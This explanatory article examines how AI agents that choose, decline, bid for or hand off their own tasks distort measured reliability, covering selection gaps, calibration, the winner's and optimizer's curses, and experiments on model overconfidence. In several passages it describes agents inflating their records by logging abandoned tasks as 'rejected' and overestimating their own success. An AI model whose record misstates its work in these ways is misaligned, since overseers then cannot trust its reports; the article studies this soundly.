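# When AI agents choose their own tasks: effects on measured reliability and on where failures fall

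## How AI agents come to choose their own tasks, and how reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It edits files, runs programs, searches the web or deals with customers, usually over many steps and with little supervision. The usual measure of an agent's reliability is its success rate, the share of its tasks it completes correctly. On a benchmark, this rate is easy to interpret because the researcher fixes the tasks and the agent has to attempt all of them. It is harder to interpret when the agent helps choose its tasks, because it may leave out the ones it would have failed. Statisticians call this self-selection. It also occurs in opinion polls when only people who care about the subject respond.

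Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature called agent teams, which is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how one session acts as the lead, starts several others as "teammates" and writes tasks on a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate. Otherwise, a teammate that has finished its work picks up the next unassigned, unblocked task on its own.

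A task is "unblocked" when all the tasks it depends on are complete. If the tests for a login page depend on the page, no teammate can claim the tests until the page is complete. Claude Code then unblocks the tests automatically. If two teammates try to claim the same task at once, a file lock ensures that only one gets it. The lock doesn't stop teammates with different tasks from editing the same source file and overwriting each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate its own set of files.

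This gives teammates fairly little choice, because the lead wrote the list and a teammate that takes the next task doesn't have to compare tasks or estimate its chances of success. The agents have more discretion later, when teammates may stop after an error instead of recovering, and the lead may decide that the team is finished while tasks remain. The list is also a poor record of success, because it has no state for a failed task and teammates sometimes forget to mark finished work as completed.

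Many current teams don't use the task list. By December 2026, Anthropic supplied the list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, except in background and cloud sessions, where every model had them. Agents without the tools coordinate by messaging each other, which probably makes it harder to reconstruct which agent took which task.

### Forms of choice

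Some agents choose their tasks more freely. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), agents received a shared description of a grid world, and each ranked the goals it might pursue. The agents' own rankings, rather than a queue, shaped which goals each one attempted. When two agents wanted the same goal, each independently chose which of them should get it. With five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. In an Anthropic project, parallel copies of Claude wrote a C compiler, and each copy decided what to work on next.

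An agent may also accept or decline a task it is offered. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google first published in 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists four states in which a task can end: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation defines "rejected" as the agent deciding not to perform the task, either when the task is created or later, once the agent has determined that it can't or won't proceed. The protocol therefore separates refusal from failure, but uses "rejected" both for tasks declined at the outset and for tasks abandoned midway.

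The measured success rate depends on how abandoned tasks are counted. Suppose an agent starts 60 tasks, completes 48 and fails 12, for a success rate of 80%. If it had instead abandoned 8 of those 12 partway through, and they were logged as rejected, the rate would be 48 out of 52, or 92%, even though the agent completed the same 48 tasks. Counting abandoned tasks as attempts would keep the rate at 80%.

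In bidding, several agents state how well they expect to do on a task, and the one with the best bid gets it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that bids also reflect past success on similar tasks, because language models often overestimate their abilities. Researchers have run such auctions among models. These auctions are exposed to the winner's curse, in which the bidder with the highest estimate tends to do worse than it estimated.

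Finally, an agent can hand a task to another agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to its kit for building agents, describes a handoff as a tool the model can call, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". Control then moves to the specialist. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager agent that calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the reply. A handoff can move a difficult task from one agent's record to another's. *DEALS* (2026), a framework in which agents route tasks among themselves, also lets one agent resume a task that another has partly solved, which makes it unclear which agent the success or failure belongs to.

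In other systems, a user or another program chooses the agent's tasks. A user may give an agent only the jobs that seem suitable. A router, a program that assigns each task to one of several models or agents, may do the same. In *Symphony-Coord* (2026), for example, a lightweight router dispatches tasks to worker agents. The lead of a Claude Code team also acts as a router when it assigns work. Selection affects these reliability records too, but through the user's or router's errors rather than the worker's errors in judging its own abilities. A worker's description of itself can still influence the choice. Under A2A, a routing agent decides where to send work partly by reading the skills that each agent lists on its public card, and Ghumare compares the examples on that card to product copy.

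### What the measures mean

The broadest recent treatment of the subject is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it copes with faults and with rephrased instructions
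- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how bad its failures are

They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a set period under set conditions. This definition is difficult to apply to AI agents because it requires a known distribution of demands, and the open-ended requests agents receive have no fixed distribution. The definition is even harder to apply when an agent picks its own tasks, because the demands then depend partly on the agent's decisions.

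One workable way to measure reliability is to fix a set of available tasks, then measure the agent's success rate on the tasks it chose and estimate what its rate would have been on all of them. Suppose an agent is offered 100 tasks. It attempts 60 and succeeds on 48, and it would have succeeded on 10 of the other 40. Its success rate is 80% on the tasks it chose, but would have been 58% on the full set.

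| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of offered tasks that the agent attempts | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Observed reliability | Success rate on the tasks it took | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| Full-set reliability | Success rate if it attempted every task on offer | 58 of 100, or 58% |
| Self-estimate | Probability of success the agent states for a task before attempting it | "90%" for fixing a certain bug |
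| Overconfidence | Average self-estimate minus actual success rate, when positive | 90% stated, 80% achieved: 10 points |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and success rates | Of 20 tasks rated 80%, 16 succeed |
| Discrimination | How well self-estimates rank tasks the agent can do above tasks it can't | Successes rated 90% and 60%, failures 70% and 30%: the success ranks higher in 3 of 4 pairs |

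The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC in the last row of the table is 0.75.

The first three quantities are linked by an identity:

full-set reliability = coverage × observed reliability + (1 − coverage) × success rate on the untaken tasks

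In the example this is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58. Rearranging it gives the error from reading observed reliability as if it were full-set reliability:

observed − full-set = (1 − coverage) × (observed − success rate on the untaken tasks)

The error in measured reliability is the share of tasks left out times the difference in success rate between taken and untaken tasks, which here is 0.4 × 0.55, or 22 points. It can be negative if the agent takes the hard tasks and leaves the easy ones. The record doesn't contain the success rate on the untaken tasks, so if an agent attempts 60 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 48, its reliability on the full set could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

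The term "on offer" also needs care, because a blocked task in a Claude Code team is not yet available to anyone. An early failure can therefore keep later tasks from ever entering the pool.

When an agent estimates its chance of success also matters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) distinguishes the probability that a model's proposed answer is true from the probability that the model knows the answer, judged before it proposes one. Only the second can guide a decision to take a task. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents how confident they were after the agents had finished, so their figures are only indirect evidence about self-chosen tasks.

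### Calibrated, but unable to choose

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without indicating which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a code-review agent that reports about 70% confidence in every review and is right about 70% of the time.

Suppose two agents with identical abilities attempt the same 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Each succeeds on 57 of the easy tasks (95%) and 13 of the hard ones (32.5%), for 70 in total. Agent A states a 70% chance of success for every task, while Agent B states 95% for the easy ones and 32.5% for the hard ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's AUROC is 0.5 and B's is about 0.86.

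Suppose each agent now chooses 60 tasks. A can't tell from its estimates which tasks are easier, so it picks at random and succeeds on about 70% of them, the same as its reliability on the full set. B picks the easy tasks and succeeds on 95% of them. B is the more useful agent, but its record overstates its full-set reliability by 25 points, which makes it more misleading than A's.

In practice, calibration and discrimination don't always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, but not on GAIA, a set of general research and reasoning tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

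How much an agent can raise its success rate by choosing tasks also depends on how consistent its results are on each task. An agent with 60% reliability might succeed every time on a fixed 60% of tasks and fail on the rest, in which case good choices could raise its success rate to 100%. If it instead has a 60% chance of success on every task, its choices don't affect its expected success rate, because all the tasks are equally likely to fail.

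### Why difficulty needs its own yardstick

Agent A is also overconfident by 37.5 points on hard tasks and underconfident by 25 points on easy ones. This is because it reports the same confidence for every task, not because it is especially bad at judging hard ones.

The same pattern appears when an analyst defines difficulty by the agent's own results. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 identical tasks and says so, its estimates are exactly right. But if an analyst afterward labels the 30 tasks it failed "hard", the agent looks overconfident by 70 percentage points on those tasks and underconfident by 30 points on the rest. Analysts therefore have to define difficulty by something other than the agent's own results.

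Researchers can measure a task's difficulty by the success rate of other models or by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. But models with similar training may share weaknesses, and a job that is slow for a person may be quick for a machine. Benchmark designers can also grade tasks in advance, as GAIA's did with three levels that run from simple lookup to complex work with several tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination both got modestly worse at the harder GAIA levels, with considerable variation between models. Because every agent had to attempt every task, this is evidence about the agents' confidence estimates and doesn't show which tasks they would choose.

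Faulty grading can also distort reliability measurements. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task will look overconfident, and the task will look hard if other models fail it too. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration scores were markedly better on this subset.

### Two claims to test

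The first claim is that when agents select their own tasks, their observed reliability is a poor guide to their reliability on the full set of tasks. The identity above shows that this can happen, but the size and direction of the gap for real agents depend on how they choose.

The second claim is that when an agent takes a task after overestimating its chance of success, the task tends to be hard by an independent measure. There is some reason to expect this. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. Errors in the estimates should then carry over into the choices. But a selective agent also turns down many hard tasks, which never enter its record. Its unpredicted failures are those beyond the number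 its self-estimates implied. Whether they fall mainly on hard tasks depends on which hard tasks the agent accepts.

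## Theory: what choosing by a noisy self-estimate does to the failure rate

A simple model of an agent that chooses its own tasks needs three numbers. Each task on offer has a true chance of success, q. The agent states a self-estimate, s, and attempts the task if s is at least a threshold, t. Three averages then matter, where E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "given that":

- E[q] is full-set reliability, the average true chance over all the tasks on offer.
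- E[q | s ≥ t] is observed reliability, the average true chance over the tasks the agent attempts, leaving luck aside.
- E[s | s ≥ t] is the average self-estimate on those same tasks, or the success rate the agent in effect promised.

The selection gap is observed reliability minus full-set reliability. The agent's overconfidence on the tasks it attempts is the promised rate minus observed reliability. The two gaps have different causes, and an agent can have either without the other.

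### A worked example

Suppose an agent is offered 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. It judges the easy ones correctly but badly overestimates its chance of success on half of the hard ones. It attempts every task where it estimates that chance at 70% or more.

| Tasks | True chance | Self-estimate | Attempted? | Successes expected | Successes on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 90% | Yes | 45 | 45 |
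| 25 hard, overestimated | 30% | 80% | Yes | 20 | 7.5 |
| 25 hard, judged correctly | 30% | 30% | No | – | 7.5 if attempted |

The agent attempts 75 of the 100 tasks and expects to succeed on 65 of them, or 87%. It succeeds on 52.5, or 70%. If it had attempted all 100, it would have succeeded on 60. Its observed reliability is therefore 17 points below what it predicted, but 10 points above its reliability on the full set. Someone who compares the agent's record with its predictions will think it unreliable, even though the record overstates how well it would do if given every task.

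The agent fails 22.5 tasks, 12.5 more than its self-estimates implied, and all of the excess is on hard tasks. Yet hard tasks make up a smaller share of its failures (17.5 of 22.5, or 78%) than they would if it attempted every task (35 of 40, or 87.5%).

Whether failures "cluster on hard tasks" depends on the comparison. Hard tasks account for 78% of the agent's failures, which is more than their share of the tasks offered (half) or attempted (a third), but less than the 87.5% for an agent that attempts everything. An agent that picked 75 tasks at random would have 30 failures, about 26 of them on hard tasks, so choosing by a noisy self-estimate still prevents some hard failures.

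The claim that unpredicted failures cluster on hard tasks needs a stated baseline. A sensible one is the hard share of attempted tasks, because hard tasks would account for that same share of unpredicted failures if the agent overestimated every attempted task by the same amount. Here, hard tasks make up 33% of attempted tasks but 100% of unpredicted failures. This doesn't show that choosing caused the clustering. If the same agent had to attempt all 100 tasks, it would still have 12.5 unpredicted failures, all on the same 25 hard tasks, because its overestimates cause them. Choosing only removes the hard tasks that the agent judged correctly.

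The threshold also matters. The next table keeps the same tasks and self-estimates and varies only t.

| Threshold | Tasks attempted | Promised | Observed | Overconfidence on attempted tasks | Hard share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 72.5% | 60% | 12.5 points | 87.5% |
| 70% | 75 | 86.7% | 70% | 16.7 points | 78% |
| 85% | 50 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0% |

A stricter threshold raises observed reliability at each step, but overconfidence gets worse before it disappears. At a 70% threshold, the agent drops the hard tasks it judged correctly but keeps the ones it misjudged, and at 85% it drops the misjudged ones too.

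### How selection turns unbiased errors into overestimates

The agent in the example is overconfident even before it chooses tasks. Its self-estimates average 72.5% over all 100 tasks, while its true success rate is 60%. Selection adds about 4 points to this overestimate. Language models are often overconfident on average, but selection would make an agent overestimate its success rate on the tasks it chose even if its self-estimates were right on average.

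For example, if the agent instead rates 10 of the hard tasks at 80% and the other 40 at 17.5%, its estimates still average 30% on hard tasks and 60% over all 100 tasks, both of which are correct. With a threshold of 70%, it attempts 60 tasks, expects 53 successes (88%) and gets 48 (80%). The five unpredicted failures are again all on hard tasks. On the 40 hard tasks it declined, it expected 7 successes and would have had 12. Those five extra successes would balance the five failures, but nobody sees them because the agent never attempts the tasks.

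Marks (2013) named this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, without looking for the best. According to Marks, decision-makers systematically overvalue uncertain prospects when they accept them because their estimated value passes a positive threshold.

The effect depends on whether the agent's self-estimates are calibrated or only unbiased. They are unbiased if, among tasks with a true success chance of 30%, the self-estimates average 30%. They are calibrated if the agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, and likewise for every other rating. The modified agent is unbiased but far from calibrated, because it succeeds at only 30% of the hard tasks it rates at 80%.

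A perfectly calibrated agent is not overconfident on the tasks it attempts, wherever it sets the threshold. Its self-estimates are right on average at each level above the threshold, so they are also right on average across all the tasks it attempts. The selection gap still remains, as it did for the calibrated Agent B in the earlier comparison.

### Which tasks carry the overestimates

In the examples so far, the errors fall on hard tasks because the examples put them there. A more general version gives every self-estimate a random error that follows a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation σ. The agent attempts a task when the error is large enough to lift the self-estimate to the threshold, that is, when it is at least t − q. Write a = (t − q)/σ for the distance to the threshold in units of noise, φ(a) for the height of the standard bell curve at a and Φ(a) for the area to the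 left of a. Then, for a task with true chance q:

selection probability = 1 − Φ(a)

average overestimate if attempted = σφ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

unpredicted failures per task on offer = σφ(a)

The selection probability is the chance that the agent attempts the task. The third line is the product of the first two. With a threshold of 70%, and ignoring the fact that a probability can't exceed 100%, the formulas give:

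| True chance | Noise (σ) | Attempted, per 100 on offer | Average overestimate if attempted | Unpredicted failures, per 100 on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 84 | 3 points | 2.4 |
| 60% | 10 points | 16 | 15 points | 2.4 |
| 60% | 20 points | 31 | 23 points | 7.0 |
| 30% | 10 points | almost none | – | almost none |
| 30% | 20 points | 2 | 47 points | 1.1 |

The noise is the same in the first two rows. The agent attempts most of the 80% tasks whether it overestimates or underestimates them, so the errors mostly cancel. It attempts a 60% task only if it overestimates that task by at least 10 points. The average overestimate is therefore about five times as large for attempted 60% tasks as for attempted 80% tasks, but the agent attempts about a fifth as many 60% tasks, so the two groups produce the same number of unpredicted failures.

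When self-estimates are equally noisy for all tasks, unpredicted failures cluster near the threshold, not on the hardest tasks. An agent would choose a task with a 30% chance of success only if it overestimated that chance by four standard deviations, which almost never happens.

Noisier estimates on hard tasks change this. Doubling the noise on the 60% tasks roughly triples their unpredicted failures, because the agent accepts twice as many of them and overestimates each one by more. The agent now accepts even some of the 30% tasks. So the clustering claim, when it counts failures, holds only if errors are larger on hard tasks or lean toward optimism there. The modestly worse calibration and discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found on harder GAIA tasks suggest this, although their agents gave those estimates after finishing the work.

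### Choosing the best of several candidates

An agent using a threshold judges each task separately. In an auction among agents, or when one agent picks the most promising task from a list, only the highest estimate is selected, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose n agents bid on a task and each has the same true chance q of succeeding. Each bid is q plus an independent error that averages zero, so the winning bid is q plus the largest of the n errors. If one error falls below x with probability F(x), all n do with probability F(x)ⁿ, which is smaller. The largest error therefore tends to be positive even though the errors average zero. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average of the largest error is a fixed multiple of σ for a given n.

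The top estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated these multiples in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces them in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If every agent has a true chance of 60% and the noise is 10 points, the winning bid averages 68.5% with three bidders and 75.4% with ten, but the winner succeeds 60% of the time in both cases.

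The result doesn't require candidates of equal ability. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that unbiased estimates can't lead to an underestimate of the winner on average:

1. Compare the winner with the candidate who is truly best. The best candidate's true chance is at least as high as the winner's, so the winning estimate exceeds the winner's true chance by at least as much as it exceeds the best candidate's.
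2. The winning estimate is the highest, so it is at least as high as the best candidate's own estimate.
3. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's error, and that error averages zero.

Real differences among the candidates make the overestimate smaller, because the best candidate is then chosen more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates. With noise of 10 points and true chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, the best candidate is chosen 73% of the time and the top estimate is 5.4 points too high. With true chances of 30%, 60% and 90%, the best candidate is chosen 98% of the time and the overestimate is 0.7 points. Because of a simulation error, the original paper had reported the 5.4-point overestimate as 2.2 points.

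The effect is also weaker when the candidates share errors. If two equal candidates are each as likely to estimate too high as too low, and their errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high three times in four. If they always err in the same direction by the same amount, it is too high half the time, and choosing between them adds no bias. An auction among copies of one language model may be close to the case of shared errors. The winning bid would then still reflect any shared tendency to overestimate, but the competition would add little to it.

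### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy treats each self-estimate as a noisy measurement and moves it toward the average. Let m be the average true chance over comparable tasks, τ the standard deviation of the true chances around m, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow bell curves, then:

corrected estimate = m + w(s − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation in self-estimates that reflects real differences between tasks. Suppose m is 60% and both τ and σ are 10 points, so that w is one half. A self-estimate of 90% is then corrected to 75%. If σ is instead 20 points, w is 0.2 and the same self-estimate is corrected to 66%. With a threshold of 70%, the agent should attempt the task in the first case and decline it in the second.

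The corrected estimate is the Bayesian posterior mean, which is the average true chance given the original estimate and what was known beforehand. It is calibrated by construction, so an agent that uses it to choose gets what it expects on average, however many options it compares. This holds only if m, τ and σ are right, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get these distributions.

An agent could get them from its past results, but those results overstate m if the agent chose its own tasks. In the 100-task example, it would infer an average of 70% from its record and shrink its estimates toward that, when the true average is 60%.

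Shrinkage also does not reduce the selection gap and may widen it. If the agent in the example learned that the hard tasks it rates at 80% succeed 30% of the time, it would decline them and attempt only the 50 easy tasks. It would predict 90% success and achieve it, but its record would overstate its full-set reliability by 30 points, up from 10. Estimating full-set reliability requires other methods, such as weighting the results or assigning some tasks at random.

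Correcting the estimates doesn't always change the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If all the options have the same noise and the same prior average, shrinkage keeps them in the same order, so the agent picks the same one. If the noise is unequal, the order can change. In the example above, the 90% estimate with 20 points of noise shrinks to 66%, while an 80% estimate with 10 points of noise shrinks only to 70% and becomes the better choice.

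### Auctions, optimizers and differing beliefs

Three literatures describe versions of this effect. They are easy to run together, but a correction that works for one may fail for another.

The winner's curse in the strict sense comes from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases because a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modeled their hypothesis and found that it held much more generally. Many economists doubted that firms would keep making the same mistake, and Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, explain that field data can rarely show whether they do, because overbidding can have other causes.

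An oil lease is worth roughly the same to every company, but each company has its own estimate of that value. Economists call this a common-value auction. Kagel and Levin work through a case in which each estimate can miss the true value by up to a known amount, ε, in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Taken alone, a bidder's estimate is right on average. But if the highest estimate wins, the winner learns that everyone else's was lower, and the expected value of the lease falls below the winner's estimate by:

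ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is 60% of ε with four bidders and 75% with seven. If estimates can be off by up to $10 million, the winner among four should expect the lease to be worth $6 million less than it estimated.

Here the winner overestimates even though each bidder is calibrated on its own, because winning depends on how its estimate compares with others it hasn't seen. A bidder that shrinks its estimate using only its own information will still be too optimistic when it wins. To correct for this, it also has to account for the number of rivals and how closely their estimates track the same unknown quantity.

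How far this applies to AI agents depends on what they are uncertain about. If success depends mainly on how hard the task is, the agents are all estimating nearly the same thing, as oil companies do, and the most confident bidder has probably misread the task. If it depends on skills that differ between agents, and each knows its own skills well, a high bid is a good reason to choose that agent. Success on most tasks probably depends on both.

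When a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than estimated on average. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even without rival decision-makers. An agent choosing from a task list is in this position. Because it has all the estimates, it can correct the bias by shrinking them toward the prior mean, provided the amount of noise in them is known.

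*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models agents with different prior beliefs about how likely each action is to succeed. Each agent chooses the action it thinks most likely to succeed, so it is more likely to choose an action whose chances it has overestimated than one whose chances it has underestimated. Suppose two projects each have a true 50% chance of success. One agent estimates 60% for the first and 40% for the second, and another estimates the reverse. The estimates for each project average to the true 50%, but each agent picks the project it rates at 60%, thinks the other has picked the worse one, and succeeds half the time.

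Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), summarizing the model in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, note that the overoptimism grows as beliefs become more spread out and as the number of projects increases. The optimizer's curse grows with noise and the number of options in much the same way.

An agent that knows its estimates are noisy has a reason to shrink them, but Van den Steen's agents don't, because they regard their beliefs as correct. They also tend to credit their own choices when they succeed and blame outside factors when they fail, which would make it harder for them to learn from results. The students and managers in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* were overoptimistic, which suggests that people also overlook the link between choice and error.

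### Acceptance filters

Hu and Tang (2026) tested parts of this theory in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using language models that chose changes to their own instructions rather than tasks. The model rewrites its instructions, scores each rewrite on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The measured gain corresponds to the self-estimate, and the requirement to beat the current version corresponds to a threshold of zero.

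Their first proposition gives the average overestimate for the best-scoring of several candidates on fresh questions. In the notation used for shrinkage, it is:

(1 − w) × √(τ² + σ²) × κ

Here κ is a multiple that depends on the number of candidates, and it is 0.85 for three. With three candidates and τ and σ both at 10 points, the overestimate is 6 points, compared with 8.5 when the candidates are equally good. Correct shrinkage removes the overestimate.

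An acceptance filter can make a harmful rewrite look helpful. Hu and Tang consider a rewrite that lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Its measured effect is right on average. But if the system keeps the rewrite only when its measured effect is positive, the rewrites it keeps look better than they are by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. They appear to raise accuracy by about half a standard deviation, when each one lowers it by a full standard deviation. The same calculation gave the 15-point overestimate above for a 60% task with a 70% threshold and 10 points of noise.

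The second proposition gives the best threshold for a single decision when the candidates' errors are independent. If the average candidate changes accuracy by μ, the system should accept only a measured gain above:

−μ × σ²/τ²

If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points and the noise is twice as large as the real variation between rewrites, the system should accept a rewrite only when its measured gain is more than 8 points. Similarly, an agent choosing tasks should require a higher self-estimate before taking one when most tasks on offer are beyond it and its estimates poorly distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't.

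A third proposition covers the extreme case, in which every candidate change is equally harmful and their measured scores differ only because of noise. If the system draws new test questions each time, its true performance gradually falls even though every change it accepts shows a measured gain. The system accepts these harmful changes more often when it considers more candidates and less often when it tests them on more questions.

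Hu and Tang's experiments supported the predicted size of the effect on average. For 72 changes accepted in the first round, the gain measured on 16 questions was 9.1 points too high, compared with a predicted 9.0. The overestimate was 3.2 points with 64 questions (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3). The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. In one, the model predicted an overestimate of 5.9 points, but the observed figure was 1.9. Over whole runs, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with a set of 16, and by 1 to 5 points with a set of 256.

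In one check with 16 questions, shrinkage cut the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6. But a stricter acceptance rule based on the same theory didn't improve complete runs. Runs using it ended 2.1 points lower on average than runs that accepted any apparent gain, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The runs reused the same questions in every round, while the propositions assume fresh ones. The models were also fairly small and the experiments included no agent tasks, so the results support the general mechanism more than any particular figure for agents choosing work.

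### Errors where data are sparse

The remedies so far assume that noise is random, so a fresh estimate would contain a fresh error, but some errors would recur. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies organizations that fit a statistical model to past data, use it to choose the best action for each case and then use a model to predict the benefit. The bias in that prediction is the model's average error over the actions chosen, which can be large even when the average error over past data is close to zero.

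In their simplest example, the outcome rises steadily as a setting goes from 0 to nearly 1, then falls to zero at 1. A straight line fitted to data from the whole range describes almost all of it well. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks 1, where the true outcome is zero. If the fall begins at 0.99, the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum outcome at 1, even though its average squared error is only about 0.3% of the square of the maximum.

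More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the line would still be wrong in the same place. Checking the model against a second one fitted to a separate part of the data wouldn't help either, because both would share the error. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the predictions are accurate, stable and calibrated, the past data are randomized, the model family contains the truth, and separate data are used for checking. In their proof, the error comes from regularization, which keeps a model's estimates stable by pulling them toward simple values where data are scarce.

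They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations under conditions where no assignment could raise expected employment. The usual method still reported gains of around 60%.

An agent's self-estimates could fail in the same way, though Bastani and colleagues didn't study agents. Suppose an agent is well calibrated on ordinary programming work but has little experience with one old database system, and mistakes that system's tasks for routine ones. These tasks are rare, so they barely affect its measured calibration. But if the agent can choose the tasks it rates highest from a large pool, the database tasks may make up much of what it chooses. Asking it to estimate again would probably produce the same error.

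This also qualifies the earlier result about calibrated agents. Calibration prevents overconfidence on attempted tasks if it holds for the tasks now on offer and the agent chooses only by its self-estimate. Calibration on last year's tasks doesn't guarantee either condition. Unfamiliar tasks also aren't always hard, and an agent may misjudge a task that other models solve easily. Errors in sparse regions therefore support the clustering claim only to the extent that rare tasks are also hard.

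### When the effect vanishes or reverses

If every self-estimate equals the true chance, the agent is not overconfident about the tasks it chooses, but the selection gap remains. In the 100-task example, the gap would be at its maximum of 30 points.

Selection also adds no overconfidence if the agent makes the same error on every task. An agent that overestimates its chance of success by 15 points on every task chooses the same tasks as an accurate agent with a threshold 15 points lower. The overestimating agent is overconfident by 15 points on the tasks it attempts, as it is on the full set, and its unpredicted failures fall on easy and hard tasks in proportion to how many of each it attempts.

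The clustering can reverse if the agent avoids hard tasks. Suppose it rates the 50 easy tasks at 95% instead of the true 90%, and declines all the hard ones. On average it will fail 5 tasks, 2.5 more than it predicted, and all of them will be easy. A cautious agent could therefore produce a record that seems to refute the clustering claim, even if it would be very overconfident on the hard tasks it never tried.

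The selection gap can also be negative. An agent might attempt mostly hard tasks because they pay more or because people keep the easy ones for themselves. If the agent in the example attempted all 50 hard tasks and 10 easy ones, it would succeed on 40% of them, below its full-set reliability of 60%.

General underconfidence can cancel the winning bidder's overestimate, but competition may outweigh the underconfidence. If agents of equal ability underestimate themselves by 10 points on average and the noise is 10 points, the winning bid is 1.5 points too low among three agents and 5.4 points too high among ten. Kagel and Levin describe a 1983 classroom experiment in which business students, in groups of 4 to 26, bid on jars of coins and paper clips worth $8.00 each. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, although a few grossly inflated bids strongly influenced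 that average.

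## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

How much self-selection distorts an agent's record depends on how far the agent misjudges its chance of success, and on which tasks. Researchers can measure both by asking the agent to estimate its chance of success on every task in a set, then having it attempt them all so that its choices don't distort the results.

### Single coding tasks

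Barkan and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python problems. They showed a model each problem and asked it to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving the problem in one try. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing it later would be "a very costly mistake". The model wrote the code in a separate session.

The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. All were overconfident, but most could rank tasks by how likely they were to succeed at them better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did no better on either measure. In the Claude family, however, overconfidence fell steadily and ranking tended to improve as general capability rose. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

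Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a problem before estimating whether they would succeed. But an agent that reasons before accepting a task might make better estimates.

### Estimates before, during and after longer tasks

Longer tasks avoid this problem, because an agent can't finish them by reasoning alone. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes a reported fault in a real software project. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agents in their instructions that the test was about the accuracy of these estimates.

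All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination (how well their estimates ranked successes above failures). They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

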